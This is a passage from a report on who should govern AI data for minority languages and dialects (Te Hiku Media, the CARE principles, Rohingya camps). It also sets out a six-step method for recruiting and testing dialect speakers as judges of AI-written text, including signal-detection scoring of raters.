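Elected councils and tribal governments have an advantage over the others because community members can remove them. They can also sign a contract with a developer. But voters usually choose them for their views on land or housing, and people who have moved away may have no vote. Many communities have no such body. In the Rohingya camps, CLEAR Global advises aid workers to respect imams and majhis, the camps' block leaders. That is good advice for gaining people's trust, but it does not give majhis a mandate over the language, since the Bangladeshi authorities originally appointed them and nearly all are men.

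Ordinary users have a strong claim to decide, particularly about the output they receive themselves, because they live with the results. But in a simple vote, speakers of large dialects could outvote speakers of small ones. Users also cannot object to errors they cannot see, such as a mistranslated warning that reads well in Rohingya.

Who should decide depends on the decision. A public notice needs one spelling, so an accountable body should choose it after hearing from speakers of the smaller dialects. In a private chat, each user can choose their own spelling.

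### Te Hiku Media and the CARE principles

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known example of a community organisation that controls its own language technology. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people read Māori sentences aloud. Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser.

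Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted the data. It uses a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, rather than an open licence. Under this licence, it looks after the recordings without claiming to own them and allows uses that benefit Māori. People had a reason to contribute because they knew the organisation and could complain to it, neither of which is possible with an anonymous rating platform.

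The arrangement has limits. Five northern iwi control Te Hiku, but Māori varies by region. Some speakers in the west use a catch in the throat where others say "h", and many people in Waikato write long vowels with double letters, while the national language commission recommends a line over the vowel. A northern broadcaster has no obvious right to settle these matters for speakers elsewhere. A licence also cannot protect recordings that are already online. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of web audio labelled as Māori.

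The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, express a similar idea in general terms. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020), Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues explain that CARE complements earlier open data principles, which aimed to make data easy to find and reuse but paid little attention to who held power over it. Ratings are also data, so under CARE a people whose members scored a model's replies should have a say in who reuses the scores and for what.

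A speech community may also refuse the technology. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) advises developers to involve language communities in deciding what their data is for, and to identify where people don't want the technology. CLEAR Global released its Marma data with permission from the original writers and community representatives. Anyone may use the data for non-commercial purposes under the licence's terms, but commercial users need the rights holders' permission. This gives the community less control than Te Hiku has, but researchers can check and improve the data without negotiating first.

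Some researchers object that tighter control slows work on languages that already have too little data. The delay is a real drawback, especially in an emergency, when a refugee may need an imperfect translation today. But the community may reasonably accept it, and a developer who overrides that decision has to explain why people should trust the next request for recordings.

A more serious difficulty is that CARE assigns authority to a people without specifying who among them should exercise it. It works best where a recognised body already exists. African American English has millions of speakers but no council, and the Rohingya have no government that represents them. One Rohingya man told CLEAR Global (2019) that his language was a "black language", his people's term for languages without much power. Where no single body can give permission, a developer has to consult several groups separately,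 including women as well as men and long-term refugees as well as new arrivals. It also has to publish what each group wanted and make its choice easy to reverse.

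## How to choose and test judges

In 1876 the dialectologist Georg Wenker began sending 40 sentences in standard German to the Rhineland, asking for translations into the local dialect. Senft (2009) notes that teachers and priests usually did the translating in early surveys like Wenker's. They could write and were easy to reach by post, but they were also the people most used to correcting dialect.

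Dialectologists have since developed better methods. In *The Syntactic Atlas of the Dutch Dialects*, Barbiers and Bennis (2007) describe what worked and what they regretted in a project that mapped grammar in 267 places in the Netherlands, Belgium and France. Cornips and Poletto (2005) compare the project's methods with those of a similar atlas of northern Italy in *On standardising syntactic elicitation techniques (part 1)*. According to *How to make intuitions succeed* (Buchstaller and Corrigan, 2011), speakers can give systematic ratings if researchers control for distractions such as unfamiliar words, implausible situations, long sentences and tiredness. Together with the evidence on raters, this work suggests a six-step procedure for choosing people to judge AI text.

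### Step 1: Name the variety and the question

Before looking for judges, the developer should write down the place, the age range and the question to be asked, because these determine whom to look for. "Would people in Buckie say this to a neighbour?" is a better question than "Is this good Scots?", which leaves the rater to decide whose Scots is meant and what it should be good for.

Specifying the question each judge must answer also shows which tasks need a dialect speaker. Zhou and colleagues had dialect speakers check only the wording of their prompts, and let them answer "I don't know" so they did not have to guess about unfamiliar words. Other annotators, who did not need to know the dialect, judged whether the pictures AI models made from the prompts matched a description in standard English.

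### Step 2: Recruit by upbringing, network and current use

For its interviews, the Dutch atlas looked for people aged 55 to 70 who, like their parents, had grown up in the place being studied, and who had not lived elsewhere for more than seven years. They had no higher education and used the dialect in at least one public setting. A developer can ask about most of this in a few minutes. The developer should also ask applicants whom they spend time with and how they talk with those people, since Labov's figures from Harlem show that neighbours with different friends can have different grammars.

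Certificates and professional interest are poor grounds for choosing a judge. Cornips and Poletto report that in work on a Swiss atlas, some highly educated participants, teachers and dialect enthusiasts gave answers influenced by the standard or by ideas of correctness. Local poets often rejected forms that the dialect shares with the standard because they mistook them for contamination.

The Dutch team also phoned candidates and excluded those who thought young people's dialect, or the dialect as people speak it today, was "wrong". Excluding them makes sense when studying what people say, but it would be a mistake when deciding how an assistant should write, because people with that opinion will use the assistant too.

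The atlas also excluded people who always copied the standard construction into their dialect. That rule is riskier, since the local form may be the same as the standard one in some places. A developer should check recordings or ask other locals before dropping such a rater.

### Step 3: Let insiders recruit and interview

Most of the Dutch fieldworkers spoke standard Dutch and did not know the local dialects, so participants might have shifted towards the standard when talking to them. The team therefore trained one local person to interview another. The interviewer was similar in age and background to the participant, began with a chat in dialect, and put the questions into dialect. The team generally preferred the participant's answers to the interviewer's, because the interviewer had been speaking a mixture of dialect and standard Dutch with the team.

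The Belgian fieldworkers were dialect speakers themselves and thought a regional version of their own dialect would be adequate. The two teams could not agree, so each used its own method. Barbiers and Bennis say that nobody has established which method is more reliable, though both produced patterns that matched earlier descriptions where there were any. The Dutch method took longer, and the researchers had to save their follow-up questions until the end.

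Interviewing people in a related dialect can distort their answers more than interviewing them in the standard language. Cornips and Poletto found this in regions such as Veneto and Piedmont, where a prestigious regional dialect interfered with people's answers more than standard Italian did. The local dialect was still the best choice, and standard Italian was the next best when no local interviewer was available. Similarly, an interviewer who spoke Cairene Arabic might distort judgments of Sa'idi more than one who used Modern Standard Arabic, though this would need testing.

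### Step 4: Present sentences aloud and in context

People reject good dialect sentences for reasons unrelated to grammar. In a 1995 survey of the Rhineland, one man rejected every version of a sentence because his dialect did not have the word "herrlich" ("pleasantly"). *Sociosyntax and the weight of the linguistic within sociolinguistics* (Childs, 2025) mentions a Belfast speaker who rejected "There's three people coming to the party". The speaker accepted "there's" with a plural but thought three people were too few for a party. A rating alone would not have shown either reason, so raters need space for comments.

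Putting a test sentence in a short story can prevent some of these misunderstandings. Buchstaller, Corrigan and colleagues did this with every grammar sentence they tested for *T-to-R and the Northern Subject Rule* (2013). In one story, the police are looking for a witness to a supermarket robbery, and a child called Suzie points at a little girl and says, "That's the girl seen it." Half of the 149 sentences were fillers, which made it harder to guess what the researchers were testing. Context also helped with "anymore", which Labov's team had found hard to ask about. Childs notes that judgments became more consistent when the sentence was a complaint, such as "Farmers are pretty scarce around here anymore."

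The Dutch atlas began with a postal survey of 424 sentences, and Barbiers and Bennis list its drawbacks. Most participants had to invent a spelling for their dialect, and writing may have made them more formal. The researchers could not write the sentences in dialects they did not know, so people may have rejected some because of a word or a sound. Still, in most cases the geographic patterns were very similar to those from the interviews, so a written task is a reasonable start when interviews are too expensive.

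A local person should read AI text aloud to the raters, because unnatural intonation or foreign sounds can lead them to reject grammatical sentences. A synthetic voice could easily cause this. If users will read the text rather than hear it, the spelling needs a separate check.

### Step 5: Ask what people here say before asking what is good

Preference ratings usually ask judges a question like "Which do you like better, A or B?" This often produces more agreement than asking about one sentence, but Labov points out that the question suggests to an untrained judge that both sentences are possible.

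Cornips and Poletto recommend asking first whether people ever come across a form in the local dialect, and then how common it is. For grammar, Buchstaller and colleagues used a four-point scale from "would never be used here" to "People around here use this type of sentence a lot." With questions about local usage, raters can report a stigmatized form without admitting that they use it. A yes is still not proof, since people sometimes wrongly believe that their neighbours say something. "Here" also has to mean a place small enough for the rater to know.

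The developer also has to mention the local form, because people may not volunteer it. In Limburg, in the south of the Netherlands, speakers can add "zich" ("himself") to a sentence about Jan drinking a beer in two minutes, which standard Dutch does not allow. In a written questionnaire, people used this "zich" in only two of 35 places. The dialect also allows the sentence without "zich", so most people gave the version that matches standard Dutch.

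Speakers in northern Italy did the same when their dialect offered a choice, but they always supplied a word the dialect required, even though standard Italian forbids it. Interference from the standard language may therefore be hardest to notice where both forms are possible. A rater could "correct" every optional local form in an AI reply and leave a text without errors that has lost much of what makes it local.

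Asking people to rephrase sentences does not solve this. In *Measuring Syntactic Variability in the Linguistic North*, Buchstaller, Corrigan and Holmberg tried five kinds of task on 16 speakers recruited through friends of friends. Rephrasing was highly problematic because participants avoided vernacular forms. Maher found that people rarely write fake AAE when they transcribe speech, which is encouraging, but a rewriting task may still fail to bring out real dialect.

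Some questions are too detailed for people to answer about anyone's speech but their own. In parts of northern England, a "t" can sound like an "r", as in "gerroff" for "get off". Few people could say which words their neighbours do this with, so Buchstaller and colleagues asked participants about their own speech. People in Newcastle firmly rejected "carra" for "cat a". In Hawick, a Scottish town, nearly all the positive answers came from one woman who apparently misunderstood the task. She said yes to words such as "butter", which already contain an "r". A few practice questions might have revealed the confusion.

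### Step 6: Keep ratings separate by group

Averages can hide opposite trends. Buchstaller and colleagues asked eight people in each town about verbs that take "-s" where standard English verbs don't, a pattern related to "The lambs is oot the field".

| Average rating (1 to 4) | Newcastle | Hawick |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.11 | 1.98 |
| Aged 15 to 25 | 2.30 | 1.76 |
| Aged 55 and over | 1.93 | 2.19 |

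The towns look alike until the results are split by age. Eight people are too few to establish a trend, but the researchers could spot a possible one only because they recorded ages. Developers should store each rater's place, age group and main variety with every rating, even if they don't yet plan to use separate labels.

Judges who disagree about a sentence do not always speak different dialects. Labov describes research on "All the boys didn't leave", which most people took to mean that some of the boys left and a minority took to mean that none did. One linguist proposed that the two groups spoke different dialects. A colleague of Labov's then wrote a puzzle about squares and triangles that made sense only with the minority reading, and 23 of 24 people solved it that way. Before dividing a panel, a developer should check whether the disagreement disappears in a different context.

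### Testing a rater against recorded speech

Someone can meet every recruitment criterion and still judge badly. If recordings exist, a developer can test a rater by playing sentences that local people have said, mixed with altered versions that they would not say. The rater judges whether local people would say each one.

Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, propose a way to analyse such answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use in research on memory, separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they say yes. The measure of the first is called d′ ("d prime"):

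d′ = z(share of attested sentences accepted) − z(share of unattested sentences accepted)

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 40% becomes −0.25 and 5% becomes −1.64. Adding the two z values instead of subtracting them, then multiplying the sum by −½, gives c, a measure of bias that is negative for lenient raters and positive for strict ones.

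| Rater | Attested sentences accepted | Unattested sentences accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | +0.82 |
| Cannot tell them apart | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |

The lenient and strict raters distinguish real dialect from fakes about equally well. With 50 sentences of each kind, the rough 95% margin of error on each d′ would be 0.6 or 0.7, so the difference of 0.11 could easily be due to chance. A developer would keep only the lenient rater after testing both on real dialect alone, and only the strict rater after testing both on fakes alone.

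If half the sentences are attested, the strict rater is right 91% of the time when she says yes but only 66% of the time when she says no. The lenient rater is right 69% of the time when he says yes and 86% of the time when he says no. A developer could therefore use the strict rater's approvals to confirm good sentences and the lenient rater's rejections to catch bad ones.

A single d′ can hide the effect of stigma. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of the attested sentences whose local features nobody notices, but only 10% of those with features that teachers condemn. She also accepts 10% of the unattested sentences of each kind. If the test has equal numbers of each kind, her overall d′ is a respectable 1.28, but it is 2.56 for the unnoticed features and 0 for the condemned ones. The developer can rely on her for the unnoticed features and should ask someone else about the condemned ones.

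The choice of sentences also affects the score:

- **Attested sentences** should contain forms that several speakers have used, to exclude slips of the tongue. They should not all be rare. Jamieson and colleagues cite a German study in which people accepted over 80% of common word orders and under 10% of impossible ones, but only 20% to 60% of those that were grammatical and rare. If a rater accepts 10% of the fakes, her d′ would be 2.12 on attested forms that she accepts 80% of the time, and 1.03 on rarer ones that she accepts 40% of the time.
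- **Unattested sentences** are harder to find, because a form can be missing from the recordings by chance, as Childs warns. Each fake should break a pattern that linguists have described or that several other speakers have confirmed. It is best to make fakes by changing one feature of a real sentence, so that the topic and style do not give them away.

If a rater accepts all or none of the sentences of one kind, z is infinite. *When Visual Cues Do Not Help the Beat*, a study of how well people detect grammatical errors, replaced 100% with 99% and 0% with 1%.

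There is no obvious pass mark, but it helps to compare locals' scores with those of people who have never lived in the area. If the outsiders do as well, the fakes are probably too easy to spot.

### When there are no recordings

Many under-documented varieties have no usable recordings, so the developer has to collect evidence first. The best option is to ask several speakers to tell a story, such as one about an accident they nearly had or the one shown in a wordless picture book. Forms that at least two of them use can count as attested. Stories contain few instructions or polite questions, which AI assistants often write, so speakers should also act out scenes such as explaining to a neighbour how to renew an identity card.

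Back-translation tests meaning. One speaker translates the AI's reply into a shared language without seeing the original, and someone else compares the two. This could have caught the Rohingya glossary's word for "complaint", which would have been translated back as something like "court case". Back-translation is a poor test of naturalness, because a good translator can turn a clumsy sentence into a smooth one.

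A second speaker can also listen to the reply and explain its instructions. Labov found that people are more reliable at interpreting a sentence, without thinking about its grammar, than at judging it. But this tests only whether the reply is understandable, and speakers can understand a reply that isn't good dialect.

Testing the same construction more than once can at least expose careless raters. The Italian atlas tested one construction with five similar sentences, and participants normally gave consistent answers. A rater whose answers vary across such sentences may be guessing.

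### Matching judges to questions

The four questions hidden in "Which reply is better?" need different judges and different tests.

| Question | Suitable judge | How to test the judge | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wording possible? | People who grew up in the place and still use the variety there | d′ on attested and unattested sentences, with stigmatized forms scored separately | Rejecting forms that teachers condemn |
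| Would speakers naturally put it that way now? | Daily users of several ages from the same place | Comparison with recent recordings or elicited stories, using whole passages as well as sentences | Missing dialect that is too dense; applying the norm of another generation |
| Is it fitting for an assistant to say? | A broad sample of intended users, including those who mix varieties | No answer key exists; ask again after they have tried good versions of both styles | Treating a dislike of bad imitation, or a rule from school, as a wish for the standard |
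| Is the reply helpful? | Someone who understands the variety and knows the subject | Replies with known mistakes, each shown in dialect and in the standard | Trusting the same facts less in dialect |

One person may qualify for several rows. A retired nurse from Upper Egypt could judge both the wording and the medical content of a reply in Sa'idi, but her opinion on how an assistant should sound would count the same as any other user's.

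### What developers have already tried

AI researchers have used parts of this procedure. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, working on Thai dialects, and Oh and colleagues, working on varieties of English, asked separate questions about dialect and the quality or suitability of a reply. Zhou and colleagues matched raters to dialects and had two speakers check every AI-written prompt. Oh's team also asked how people generally speak, but the question was about whole countries. Finch and colleagues played AI replies aloud to AAE speakers to find out which chatbot the speakers liked, not which sentences were possible in AAE. The evidence for estimating separate labels for each group comes largely from simulations.

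Other parts come from linguistics or psychology, and apparently nobody has tested them on AI output. They include recruiting raters by their social networks, having one local person interview another in dialect, and scoring raters with d′ against local recordings. These methods may work less well on AI text, because the atlases used single sentences and a chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs.

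A small trial would be enough. Raters chosen in this way and ordinary platform raters could judge the same 100 AI-written sentences, some with forms common in local recordings and others with known fakes. If the first group did no better at telling the real forms from the fakes, the extra effort would be hard to justify.

### Objections to selecting raters by background

The most obvious objection is that fieldwork on this scale is impractical. Barbiers and Bennis admit that every part of the Dutch atlas took more time, energy and money than they had expected, and a developer covering 50 languages will not send fieldworkers to 267 places for one of them.

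But the developer doesn't have to follow the whole procedure for every label. Testing 20 raters on 100 sentences, at half a minute each, takes under 17 hours in total. Finding and transcribing the recordings takes longer, though the developer can reuse them. The Dutch team used its cheap postal survey to shorten the expensive interviews by dropping questions about constructions that did not occur in an area.

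Strict criteria may exclude everyone in a small community. Barbiers and Bennis found it very hard to recruit enough people where a dialect was weak. If a language has 30 speakers, most of them elderly and some living in the city, a developer should ask whoever is willing and record their backgrounds, but not reject anyone because of them. With only three raters, it is better to publish what each accepted and leave disputed forms unsettled.

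Privacy is harder to protect in such places. The Dutch atlas kept personal details in a separate database, but a neighbour could still recognise a voice. Küpers plans to paraphrase the questions that Namibian users send to his assistant, remove names and numbers, and use no more than three questions from any one person. Similar limits would suit recordings. Comparing people's judgments with their own speech is especially intrusive, because it can show that someone uses a form she has just called ignorant. Developers should test judges on other people's recordings and keep individual scores private.

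A more serious objection to selecting judges by background is that the developer ends up deciding who is an authentic speaker. The Dutch criteria describe someone whose family has not moved, who has not been to university and who is nearing retirement. Cornips and Poletto explain that the atlas used speakers of this age because their dialect was likely to differ most from the standard. That was reasonable for mapping old differences between villages. But if a developer copied the criteria, its model would learn that a 25-year-old nurse whose mother came from the next valley speaks the dialect badly.

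Using people's backgrounds to decide which questions they answer, rather than whether they count as speakers, reduces the risk. The nurse is an excellent source on how nurses her age talk, even if she may be a poor one on the speech of the oldest villagers. Applicants should also describe their speech in their own words.

Speakers who mix varieties are the most likely to be left out when judges are chosen. The Dutch interviewers deliberately kept standard and intermediate forms out of the conversation, yet Cornips and Poletto describe such forms as normal in much of the Netherlands, where people move between dialect and standard without a clear break. Mixed speech is also normal for many long-term Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. If every rater comes from the part of a community that mixes least, the raters will see everyone else's ordinary sentences as errors.

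Küpers plans to include 30 items with English loanwords embedded in Oshiwambo, which requires translators and raters to deal with mixing. A developer could go further by treating people who mix languages as a separate group, with their own recordings and test sentences. Their mixing also follows patterns, so a model that inserts English words at random will sound as false to them as "I were crying" does to a speaker of AAE.
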